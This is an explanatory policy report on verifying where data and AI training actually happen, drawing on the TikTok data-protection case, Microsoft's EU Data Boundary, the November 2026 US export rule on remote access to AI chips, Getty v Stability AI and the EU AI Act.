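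These 105 countries are places from which data might be accessed, not necessarily places where Microsoft stores police files or where anyone has opened one. In a May 2024 version of the list, Microsoft named more than 100 countries and territories where its own staff might need limited remote access, and 57 where contract staff might. It also stated that when customers can select a storage location, the data stays in its data centers there. Sayers treats sending data to a country and allowing access from it as the same thing, and European law often does too, but the risks differ. Police can't seize a disk in a country where Microsoft has only an engineer, though they may be able to pressure the engineer.

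Microsoft did not dispute the figures. It gave Computer Weekly no on-the-record response to the details and repeated an earlier statement that it complies with all laws that apply to its products and services. The SPA said it knew of all the relevant locations and risks, but did not say when it had learned of them. It also said it was not using Microsoft 365 in the cloud at the time.

Experts disagree about how much Microsoft itself knows. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer of the British government, believes the company must know its data flows thoroughly, because it balances loads between its sites second by second. Sayers doubts that it knows exactly which customer's data goes where. Both could be partly right. A provider may be able to work out from its logs where a file has been but not predict which engineer will handle the next fault. Police Scotland was asking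 mainly for information of this second kind, known in advance, which is also mainly what a TIA requires.

### What providers promise, and what they hold back

Microsoft's main answer to European concerns is the EU Data Boundary, a commitment to store and process customers' data within the EU and EFTA. In January 2023 the boundary covered customer data for most of Microsoft's main cloud services, and a year later it was extended to personal data in coded form. In February 2025 Microsoft added the storage of data from technical support, such as logs and case notes. Brill and Lorimer (2025), in *Microsoft completes landmark EU Data Boundary, offering enhanced data residency and transparency*, say the work took thousands of developers several years. The boundary is a substantial improvement because it includes processing, whereas for its core services elsewhere Microsoft generally promises only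 to store data in a given area.

The boundary still has exceptions, most of which follow from the mechanisms that hide location. Engineers abroad may access data inside it, traffic may travel outside it, and usernames and email addresses may be copied elsewhere. The boundary also doesn't cover preview services, free trials, or transfers that users start themselves, such as emailing someone in Brazil.

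Microsoft's strongest case is for the security exception. Attackers work across borders, and a pattern that looks harmless in one region's logs may clearly be an attack when analysts compare logs from several. Microsoft also argues that it can't duplicate in every region the knowledge of analysts who specialize in particular hostile states. A strict boundary could therefore make data less safe, which would hurt customers who worry mainly about theft.

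The exceptions also change. Microsoft's log shows it removed many of them between 2023 and 2025 as it moved services into the boundary. It then added an entry on Anthropic's models in January 2026 and one on Copilot in April. A customer that checked the terms in 2025 would have had to check them again.

Police Scotland asked whether it could rely on the boundary for technical support, and Microsoft replied that only customers who had signed up in the EU or EFTA were eligible. Hyde reported in *Microsoft expands data sovereignty controls for Microsoft 365 Copilot to 15 countries* that British customers were due to get a separate option by the end of 2025 to have their Copilot requests processed in the UK. Microsoft planned to extend this to 11 more countries in 2026. Providers can evidently confine more of their processing to one country or region than they do by default, if enough customers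 want it and the chips are available.

A US court can order an American company to produce its data wherever it is stored, including in Europe. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that the company would never give French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' consent. He said he could not, but that it had never happened. Computer Weekly presents the testimony as an admission that Microsoft can't guarantee the sovereignty of European data. His answer concerned who can compel Microsoft to produce data, which doesn't depend on where the data is stored.

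Providers also have a security reason to keep the exact addresses and layouts of their data centers private, because an attacker who knew which building served a bank or a police force could target it. In 2021 the FBI arrested a Texas man who had planned to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia. This risk is a reason to withhold a street address but not the name of a country, and a provider could still give the address to a regulator in confidence. In the released emails, Microsoft justified its refusals to Police Scotland by citing commercial sensitivity and confidentiality rather than the physical safety of its sites.

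## What have regulators found when they checked location claims?

European data-protection authorities seem to have rarely checked for themselves where a company keeps its data. In most of their cases about transfers, the company admits where it sends the data. When Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Facebook users' data to the United States, nobody disputed where the data had gone. The DPC's inquiry into TikTok is a better test of location claims, because for more than three years TikTok gave the regulator false information about where its data was.

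### What TikTok told the regulator

The video app TikTok belongs to the Chinese group ByteDance. The DPC supervises it for the whole EEA because TikTok's main European company is in Dublin. When the DPC was looking into reports about TikTok's data transfers in early 2021, the company told it that staff in China could open European users' data for engineering and maintenance work. CNIL and a Dutch foundation also asked for an investigation, and the DPC opened its inquiry on September 14, 2021.

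According to the Data Protection Commission's *In the matter of TikTok Technology Limited* (2025), TikTok consistently maintained that it did not store European users' data in China. It said its servers were in Virginia and Singapore, and later also in Malaysia, and that staff in China only accessed the data remotely. Those staff worked for 26 ByteDance companies in 2021 and 16 in 2022. They fixed faults, tested features, developed algorithms and investigated suspicious payments. TikTok granted access to individual employees according to their role, generally for no more than 12 months.

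TikTok gave the inquiry five transfer-impact assessments, the first in October 2021 and the last in July 2024. TikTok conceded in them that parts of Chinese law, including the laws on counter-espionage and national intelligence, did not meet European standards. But it argued that these laws posed no problem in practice, because the Chinese authorities could not lawfully make anyone in China hand over data stored abroad. Every assessment's favorable conclusion therefore depended on the servers being outside China. In the last two assessments, TikTok stated this condition and acknowledged that the contract alone would not protect data sent directly to servers in China.

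### Why remote access counts as processing in China

The DPC accepted TikTok's account of where its servers were but rejected its conclusion about where the data was processed. When an engineer in Beijing opens a user's record, the engineer's computer has to receive and handle the data, at least briefly, to display it. The GDPR's definition of processing includes retrieving, consulting and using data, so this processing takes place in Beijing even if the data is stored in Singapore.

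TikTok agreed that giving employees in China access to the data was a transfer and involved processing there, but it insisted that nothing was stored in China, quoting two dictionaries on the meaning of "storage". TikTok's assessments had examined the risk to its servers, but the DPC objected that they never explained why Chinese law would not apply to data while it was on an employee's computer in China.

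That omission decided the main part of the case. Under the duty the Court of Justice set out in Schrems II, it was enough that TikTok had failed to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" equivalent protection. The DPC didn't have to show that the Chinese authorities had taken any data, or work out for itself exactly what Chinese law allows.

In its decision of April 30, 2025, the DPC fined TikTok €485 million for this failure and another €45 million because TikTok's 2021 privacy policy had neither named China nor explained the remote access. It also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers and to stop any processing in China of data that remained there because of the remote access. Simmons & Simmons' *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes the case as the first enforcement over transfers to China and the first over remote access rather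 than storage.

The DPC punished TikTok over access to data from a location that TikTok had disclosed. It took TikTok's word for where the data was stored, and its decision states that it is "based on the assertions and representations of TikTok Ireland". By the time the DPC signed the decision, both sides knew that one of those assertions was false.

### How the storage in China came to light

TikTok's correction came at the very end of the inquiry, while the other European authorities were reviewing the DPC's draft decision and in the weeks after:

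| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 19 | TikTok's Irish company learns that some European users' data is on servers in China. |
| February 21 | The DPC sends its draft decision to the other authorities, which have four weeks to object. |
| March 14 | TikTok asks the DPC to withdraw the draft. |
| March 21 | The four weeks end without an objection. TikTok tells the DPC that it will have to correct earlier statements about its transfers, but gives no details. By its own account, it moves the data from China to Singapore the same day. |
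| March 26 | TikTok deletes the data in China, again by its own account. |
| April 9 or 11 (the decision gives both dates) | TikTok tells the DPC about the storage. |
| April 30 | The DPC adopts its final decision, which covers only the remote access. |

The decision records that TikTok's Irish company "was informed" of the problem, which suggests that someone elsewhere in the group, or a contractor, found it first. TikTok later said its own teams had discovered the data through monitoring they had set up under Project Clover. Project Clover is TikTok's program for keeping European data in a separate "enclave" of data centers in Ireland and Norway, with tighter access controls.

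The DPC did not find the data, although it had been asking TikTok about its transfers for almost three and a half years. It conducted the inquiry largely by letter. TikTok answered questions and submitted three opinions by a Chinese law professor and a report by a Princeton computer scientist on its privacy measures. An expert on Chinese law can explain which authorities may seize a server, but would not know if the company had overlooked one. The DPC also had no practical way to search a data center in China. The GDPR states that authorities may be unable to investigate activities outside their borders.

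The DPC also lost evidence because of the order of events. It learned about the storage seven weeks after TikTok's Irish company did, and two weeks after TikTok had deleted the data. The deletion protected users, but it also prevented the DPC from examining the databases as they had been. TikTok called these "limited cases" and said it had investigated them promptly and extensively. It may have needed some of the seven weeks to find out what had happened, but it could have told the DPC in February that data had turned up in China and agreed on how to preserve the evidence before deleting anything.

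The false statement did more damage than an ordinary factual error because TikTok's whole legal argument depended on it. By the reasoning in TikTok's own later assessments, the data it had stored in China was not sufficiently protected. Five successive assessments, written over almost three years, had repeated the error.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) expressed "deep concern" to TikTok that the error had prevented the regulator from investigating all of the transfers. The DPC says it opened a separate inquiry into the storage on July 4, 2025, and it does not appear to have announced an outcome yet. The new inquiry may show how a regulator establishes the facts about storage that has already ended, which the DPC did not have to do in its first inquiry.

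### The penalties on appeal

The DPC's orders have not yet stopped the transfers. TikTok appealed and asked the High Court in Dublin to put the orders on hold during the appeal. The High Court's *2025 IEHC 619* (2025) records TikTok's claim that suspending the transfers would cost it billions of euros, most of which it could not recover even if it won. The DPC replied that continuing the transfers would put the rights of 159 million monthly users at risk. The court granted TikTok's request in November 2025, and the Supreme Court agreed in April 2026. RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, reported that the High Court considered the risk to users limited and temporary, while the harm to TikTok from a suspension would be nearly impossible to quantify.

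The High Court ruled on the appeal itself on June 3, 2026, upholding both findings against TikTok in *Tiktok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commission* (Mulcahy, 2026). The company had argued that an exporter only has to satisfy itself that the data is safe. The judge considered this unworkable, according to *The TikTok decision* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. He reasoned that a law requiring an assessment must require an adequate one, so a regulator may examine whether the assessment demonstrates what it is supposed to. The regulator does not need to study the foreign country's law, since a gap in the company's own assessment is enough.

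This ruling is useful to a regulator that cannot see what happens abroad, because the company has to supply the proof. If the same principle applied to location, a regulator could act against a company that had no good evidence of where its servers were, without having to find a stray server first. But the regulator would have to ask for that evidence, and it might see no reason to, because a wrong list of servers may look complete, whereas the missing step in TikTok's case was visible in the legal argument.

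The judge did fault the DPC's choice of orders. The DPC had refused to consider the third opinion on Chinese law, and had not explained why Project Clover's privacy measures made no difference to the remedy. He canceled the orders and sent the choice of remedy back to the DPC. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* that TikTok could therefore continue the transfers in the meantime. The News International's *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026) reported at the end of June that the DPC would decide "in the coming period" whether to seek fresh sanctions. Stanciuc wrote that the fine still stood, but Mulcahy dealt with the fines in a separate judgment on June 30.

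Companies don't have to pay Irish fines until a court confirms them, so collection is slow. In *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), the Irish Times calculated in September that the DPC had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines on all companies and had collected barely €20 million, less than 0.5%.

The inquiry probably changed TikTok's behavior more than the penalties have. While it was under way, TikTok set up the European enclave, took decryption keys away from staff in China and stopped them from downloading European data. The DPC accepted that these changes were significant, although staff in China could still reach some private material, including the content of direct messages. Political pressure in Europe and the United States may also have contributed to these changes.

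### NCC Group's monitoring

TikTok mainly responds to doubts about its claims by pointing to outside monitoring of its European data. In September 2023 it announced that NCC Group, a British cybersecurity firm, would audit its data controls, monitor data flows and report incidents. When the DPC announced its fine, TikTok complained that the decision had not given enough weight to Project Clover. The Irish Times' *TikTok fined 530m by Irish data protection watchdog* (2025) quotes TikTok's claim of "unprecedented independent oversight by NCC Group".

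A technical report that TikTok gave the Data Protection Commission the same month describes the job in more detail. An outside security company would operate "security gateways", monitor security, and check what data passed through and who had access. A gateway is a controlled passage between the enclave and the rest of TikTok's systems. If an engineer in Beijing requests a record that the rules don't allow them to see, the gateway should block the request and log it for the security company to review.

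Monitoring traffic at a gateway provides much better evidence than a written assurance, because it records actual transfers. It could catch a forbidden transfer as it happened, which an annual audit probably would not. But it covers only data that passes through the gateway. Some of TikTok's older European data was outside the enclave, in data centers in the United States, Singapore and Malaysia, and a copy that had reached China by another route would not appear in the gateway's records.

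The storage in China shows the limits of the arrangement, at least in its early stages. According to the DPC, it took place during the period the inquiry covered, which ended in May 2023, so it began before TikTok announced NCC Group's appointment. TikTok says it lasted until March 2025, some 18 months after the announcement. TikTok was still introducing Project Clover for much of that time, and it says the program's monitoring eventually found the storage. It has credited its own teams with the discovery, rather than NCC Group.

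NCC Group's independence is also limited. TikTok chose the firm and pays it, and a company that runs security controls has a reason to report that they work. Auditors of company accounts have a similar conflict of interest, which the law tries to manage with professional standards, liability and public supervision. To rely on NCC Group, an outsider would need to know which systems it can inspect, whether it can report directly to the DPC without TikTok's permission, and what faults it has found. The published version of the DPC's decision is little help because most of the technical details of Project Clover are blacked out.

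### The European Commission and Microsoft 365

The European Commission wrote the standard clauses that exporters use, but it had trouble establishing where its own data went. In May 2021 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, began investigating the Commission's use of Microsoft 365, the same office software that Police Scotland later asked Microsoft about.

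In its decision of March 8, 2024, the EDPS found that the Commission's contract did not specify clearly enough which personal data Microsoft could collect and for what purposes. The Commission had also failed to work out what data would go to which recipients in which countries, so it could not tell which safeguards it needed. The EDPS ordered the Commission to stop, by December 9, 2024, sending any data from Microsoft 365 to Microsoft and its contractors in countries without an adequacy decision. The Commission and Microsoft both challenged the EDPS decision in court.

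The EDPS closed the case in July 2025 after finding that the Commission now complied. By then the Commission had specified who could receive its data outside the EEA and why. It had limited transfers to countries listed in the contract, which either had an adequacy decision or qualified under an exception for important reasons of public interest. The Commission and Microsoft had also taken technical and organizational measures. The EDPS had at least made the Commission, a large customer, obtain a list of the countries that applied to it, which Police Scotland had requested without success.

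Most of the changes the EDPS described concerned the recorded location, and it did not describe a test of where Microsoft's machines were handling the Commission's files. Some processing had probably still moved, since Microsoft finished its EU Data Boundary in February 2025. The contract also makes any transfer outside the list a breach, but if an engineer in an unlisted country opened one of the Commission's documents, the Commission would most likely have to learn of it from Microsoft.

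### The 2023 review of public-sector cloud use

The Commission was not unusual among public bodies. In 2022, the EDPS and 21 other European authorities examined how around 100 public bodies used cloud services, and the EDPB published the results in January 2023. The sample included EU institutions as well as national bodies in fields such as health, tax and education. The authorities used a common questionnaire, some to gather facts and others in formal investigations.

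Many of these bodies found it hard to negotiate with the largest providers, which tend to offer everyone the same contract. The EDPB advised public bodies to identify the transfers that occur when a cloud service is running normally and when the provider uses data for its own business. It also advised them to consider whether a foreign government could demand data that a provider keeps in the EU, and to check under what conditions their contracts let them take part in an audit. The EDPB gave this basic advice two and a half years after Schrems II, which suggests that many public bodies had not yet taken these steps.

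The review is good evidence of how little some customers knew about their own arrangements, but weak evidence of where their data was, since a hospital filling in a questionnaire has to get that answer from its provider. The authorities would have had to examine logs or visit data centers to find out whether the providers' statements were true.

### Errors that nobody reports

Regulators learned that TikTok's claim about storage was false because the company looked for errors in its own systems and reported one. They cannot count on this happening often. TikTok had been under investigation for years and had spent heavily on monitoring. An ordinary exporter, such as an insurer with a host in Mumbai, has far less reason to search for stray copies of its data, and its host may have no reason to.

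TikTok's report of the storage led to a second inquiry, so another company might decide that it is safer not to look too closely, because it cannot report what it does not know. To counter this, the GDPR requires authorities setting a fine to consider whether the company reported the violation itself and how well it cooperated. Authorities can also treat ignorance as negligence, as the DPC did when it found that TikTok should have noticed the flaws in its assessments. But these rules only deter companies that think somebody may eventually check.

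These cases cannot show how common false location claims are. Suppose 20 companies wrongly believe that they keep no data in China, and one discovers and reports its mistake. The public record will contain one case, just as it would if only one company had made the mistake. A rise in reported cases could mean that companies had become more careless or that they had started checking more carefully.

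A regulator could get a better estimate by picking companies at random, including some that nobody suspects, and tracing a sample of their files through the logs to the machines that held them. This would be expensive, and providers would have to open their records, but a few dozen thorough checks would show more about the reliability of location claims than thousands of completed assessments. The 2022 review had a sample of roughly the right size, but the authorities used a questionnaire instead of tracing files.

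## Which rules depend on where an AI model is trained?

Data-transfer law imposes duties that depend on which country personal data reaches. Few laws impose duties that depend on the country where a developer trains an AI model. A US export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts the use of chips in overseas data centers, but whether it applies depends mainly on who rents the chips. English copyright law does depend on where training takes place, which is why Getty Images dropped a central claim in its case against Stability AI. The EU's AI Act covers models offered in Europe regardless of where their developers trained them.

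### Renting chips that nobody could ship to China

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a license to send such chips to a company that is headquartered in China or has a parent company there, even if the company is located elsewhere, according to *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. One example in the BIS regulation is a Chinese cloud provider with operations outside China.

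Neither restriction stopped a Malaysian company from buying the chips and renting them to a Chinese one. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese developer could therefore use chips in Malaysia that nobody could lawfully ship to it in China.

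In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center. It had registered a Malaysian company for the purpose, with three local directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. In November 2025 the same newspaper described a deal that gave INF Tech, a Shanghai company, the use of about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta. The Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat had bought the chips. Later that month the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia.

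These accounts rest largely on unnamed sources and business records. Nobody could have confirmed them by examining the finished models, because a model carries no trace of the building where it was trained.

Under the old rules, whether a Chinese company could legally use advanced chips depended largely on where the chips were. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). US officials also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China itself. Providing remote access was generally thought to need no license, while diverting the chips would violate export controls, but a customer in China could use them over a network in much the same way in either case. Commerce Department agents and Singaporean officers visited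 Megaspeed in 2025 for on-site checks. Singapore has since confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers exported through its territory to Malaysia.

The number of chips that have physically reached China is uncertain. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that it is more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*), which exceeds the power capacity of Amazon's entire site for Anthropic at New Carlisle. If the estimate is even roughly right, a rule about rented chips addresses only part of the problem. The proposed Chip Security Act targets the other part and would require location checks on exported chips.

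### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS announced its new rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule written outside BIS.

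The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to export or re-export advanced AI chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, when the party doing so has "knowledge" that the chips are for a data center that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. The rule applies wherever the data center is located. It covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. That group contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. The bureau will decide on applications case by case.

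The rule's license covers moving the chips or changing their use, and the customer's remote access matters because it makes the use restricted. Wiley's lawyers therefore think BIS has greatly narrowed its old position on cloud computing without abandoning it entirely. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, describes the rule more broadly than its text supports, as treating remote access itself as an export.

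A volume of chips is significant if its aggregate total processing performance (TPP) exceeds 12 million. A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the threshold equals around 330 B200s.

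That is far below the size of a frontier training run such as GPT-6 Astra's, for which OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips. But the threshold would have covered the reported Malaysian rental. At the usual eight chips per server, its 300 servers would contain about 2,400 chips, or around 38 million TPP if the chips were H100s. The chips in Jakarta would exceed the threshold about sevenfold.

An operator can't avoid the rule just by splitting a customer's chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster's legal alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese developer 500 H100s in Johor and 500 in Bangkok. Each site provides 7.9 million TPP, and neither needs a license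 on its own. If the sites are linked, they provide 15.8 million TPP together and the operator needs a license.

This test works best when one company runs both sites. A developer could instead rent 500 chips from each of two unrelated operators and connect them itself. The training run would then use the two sites as one system, but the operators might not know about each other.

### Knowledge, deadlines and five more countries

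The knowledge standard limits BIS to cases where a chip exporter knew about the restricted use at the time of the transaction. But US export regulations define knowledge broadly to include awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer knowledge when a company has deliberately avoided learning the facts. A seller that ships 2,000 chips to a new Malaysian company with an offshore parent, and doesn't ask who will use them, risks being found to have known about a restricted use.

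The duty also continues after the sale. If a data center bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company, its owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a license, even if they had no part in the original sale.

Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions". For a cloud company that replaces its chips every few years, losing access to new ones could be a heavier penalty than a fine.

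A separate part of the rule does depend on where the chips go. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the party sending or transferring them reports the transactions. Stan says these reports are monthly. They should give BIS a regular record of where American companies' chips went in the five countries, but a report made at delivery won't show whether a chip is still there a year later.

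The rule also formally repealed an earlier attempt at worldwide control, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, it also covered the weights (the internal numbers that make up a trained model) of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

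### What an operator has to find out

A data center operator complies mostly by investigating its customers. BIS expects "robust due diligence", including checks on who directly or indirectly owns and controls them. The Malaysian company in the Wall Street Journal's account had local directors, so an operator would have had to trace its ownership through the offshore holding company to find the owner in China. Operators also have to check who is buying through resellers, because the rule covers indirect access.

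The operator needs to know how much computing power each of its sites provides to customers from the listed countries and whether the sites are linked. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping those customers' computing separate from everyone else's. An operator that does this will have a much clearer record of which machines a customer used than most cloud providers keep for European insurers.

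BIS generally doesn't need to know what the customer is computing. The rule covers both training and everyday use of models, so BIS doesn't have to attribute a particular run to particular chips. The exception is for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses products for an online shop or videos for a social network. These run on the same chips as language models. If a Chinese video company rents 5,000 H100s in Thailand and says they are for recommendations, somebody has to check that it isn't also using them to train a language model.

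The location of the customer's staff doesn't matter. If a French developer rents 1,000 chips in Malaysia and its engineers work from Shanghai, the data center provision doesn't apply, as long as the company and its parent are headquartered outside the listed countries. The provision would apply to a Chinese company whose engineers work from London. "Nationality" here refers to where the company is headquartered, so the engineers' citizenship is irrelevant.

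This license requirement still depends on whether the chips leave the United States. Chips that never leave are not exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so on a plain reading, a Chinese company could rent 10,000 chips in Texas without anyone needing the license.

### Industry's objections

The opinions of 2009 and 2014 give cloud companies some reason to feel that BIS changed its mind at their expense. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, BIS reassured bona fide, otherwise compliant data center operators in mid-2026 that they could keep using their chips. In the November rule, it then made what Morrison Foerster call "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier arrangements with Chinese customers. Investigating future customers more carefully doesn't help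 a company with contracts it has already performed.

Morgan Lewis warned in June 2026, in *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny*, that giving regulators more power over remote access would significantly affect companies that sell computing or software over a network. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method for adding up linked sites as issues for industry to raise with BIS, which is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

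Sellers have reportedly gone further than the rule requires. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips told "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI chips, that they would get no chips if they rented any capacity to Chinese firms. The rule lets a Chinese company rent 700 H100s without a license, but a seller can't easily monitor whether a customer stays below that threshold, and a flat refusal is simpler. AIAIAI.FYI cites SemiAnalysis's count of $12.58 billion in cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, although some of those deals may have failed for other reasons.

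Chinese developers may respond by moving training home and using overseas chips to run the finished models, according to a SemiAnalysis forecast that AIAIAI.FYI also reports. The rule would then have changed where companies train their models without requiring them to disclose the location.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

An English court had reason to ask directly where a model was trained in a copyright case. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, a London company, in the High Court in 2023. Getty alleged that Stability had copied millions of its images to train Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. Developers normally copy images onto their own or rented machines before training a model on them.

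British copyright is territorial. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives the owner the exclusive right to copy a work in the United Kingdom, so copying a photograph onto a server in Virginia doesn't infringe it, even if a British company does the copying. Getty therefore had to show that at least some of the training or development took place in Britain.

Stability asked the court to throw out this claim before trial. Its evidence was that the training had used Amazon's machines in the United States and that nobody in Britain had worked on it. The model's public documentation was consistent with this. Its section on carbon emissions listed 150,000 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips in an Amazon region called "US-east".

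Mrs Justice Joanna Smith refused the request in December 2023. She accepted that Stability's evidence, on its face, supported its account, but there was also evidence against it, including public remarks by the company's then chief executive about bringing developers to Britain. She thought the claim should go to trial, where Getty would have Stability's documents and could question its witnesses.

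Getty dropped its claim about training in its closing arguments in June 2025. The judgment of November 4, 2025 recorded that Getty acknowledged there was no evidence of training or development in the United Kingdom. The court therefore did not have to decide whether copying photographs to train a model infringes British copyright.

Getty carried the burden of proof, although the developers and Amazon held nearly all the records. TikTok, by contrast, had to demonstrate to the Irish regulator that its users' data was protected, and it lost when it couldn't. If English law had required Stability to prove that all the copying took place abroad, it would have had to account for every copy of the training images, including any on an engineer's laptop in London. The Amazon region in its documentation would have been only part of that proof. Nothing in the case suggests that the stated region was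 false, but no inspector checked it.

Another of Getty's claims didn't depend on where Stability had made the copies. The 1988 Act also forbids importing an "infringing copy", which can include an article made abroad if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article. The judge accepted that an article could be intangible, like a file of model weights, but held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store or reproduce the photographs. Getty won only a limited victory on trademarks, over pictures in which the model had reproduced Getty's watermarks.

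In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to take the import question to the Court of Appeal. Getty argues that a developer that trained a model abroad could still be liable for bringing it to Britain. A Munich court reached a broadly similar result under German law in November 2025, when it held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorized. A court that finds copies inside a model can rule on the model itself without knowing where the developer trained it.

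The case also shows that these rules apply at very different scales. Stable Diffusion's developers used 256 A100s with a combined TPP of about 1.3 million, roughly a ninth of the BIS threshold. Yet the location of those chips decided one of the largest claims in a major copyright case.

### The EU AI Act looks at where the model is sold

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform many kinds of task, like those behind chatbots) on the European market, wherever they are based. The Act still applies if the developer trained the model in Texas, while a developer that trains in Finland and offers the model only in Japan has no duty under these rules to document it. Location matters mainly because a developer established outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative inside it.

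The Act requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and its drafters foresaw Stability's defense. Recital 106, part of the explanatory text that introduces the Act, says the duty applies wherever the copying behind the training took place, so that developers can't gain an advantage in Europe by training under weaker copyright rules elsewhere. Recitals are not binding in the way articles are, so a court might still hold that European copyright law doesn't reach copying in Virginia, but the duty to have a policy would remain.

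Developers also have to document how they trained the model. Annex XI requires them to report the computing resources they used, such as the number of operations, as well as the training time, the known or estimated energy consumption and "other relevant details related to the training", but it doesn't mention location. The European Commission's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a form with entries for training time, computation and energy, but not for the country or data center.

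If a developer can't estimate its energy use because a cloud or hardware provider hasn't supplied the necessary information, the form lets it state what is missing. A similar entry for location would be easy to add. The Commission can also request further information it needs to check compliance, but it would have to explain why the place of training was relevant to a duty that doesn't depend on location.

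The Act's stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations does so. This is a total for the whole run, whereas the BIS threshold is based on how much computing power a customer has available at any moment. As a rough comparison, 760 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second and reach 10^25 in a little over a year. A developer could therefore stay under the American threshold and eventually cross the European one. To check a developer's figure, the Commission would have to account for the computation at every site, but it wouldn't need to know which countries the sites were in.

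### Processing location, access location or nationality

These rules depend on different facts, so no single kind of evidence would settle a dispute under all of them:

| Rule | What it depends on | What an investigator would need to establish |
|---|---|---|
| US rule on data centers with customers from listed countries | The customer's nationality, meaning its headquarters or its ultimate parent's | Who owns the customer, and how much computing power it gets |
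| US license for chips sent to the five added countries | Processing location, with an exemption for US-headquartered companies | Where the chips went, and whether they stayed there |
| US controls on software downloads from abroad | Access location | Where the person who downloaded the code was |
| English copyright in a claim about training | Processing location | Whether any copying took place in the United Kingdom |
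| EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | None of the three | Whether the developer offers the model in the EU |

American policy has been shifting its focus from where chips are located to who uses them, and this now includes chips inside China. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows licenses for some chip sales there on several conditions, including that the recipient screen its customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

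A timed signal from a chip could help BIS enforce the five-country license, and might have shown Getty which country Amazon's machines were in. It would not identify the owner of an offshore holding company. Proposed international agreements on AI would give governments a reason to verify where developers train their models, but none of the rules in the table requires a developer to declare that location.

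## Can an AI chip prove where it is?

A license to ship AI chips to Malaysia is of limited use if BIS can't tell whether the chips stayed there. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the bureau has no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after the first export. A chip may pass from a server maker to a distributor and then to a reseller before anyone uses it, and smugglers can step in at each sale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

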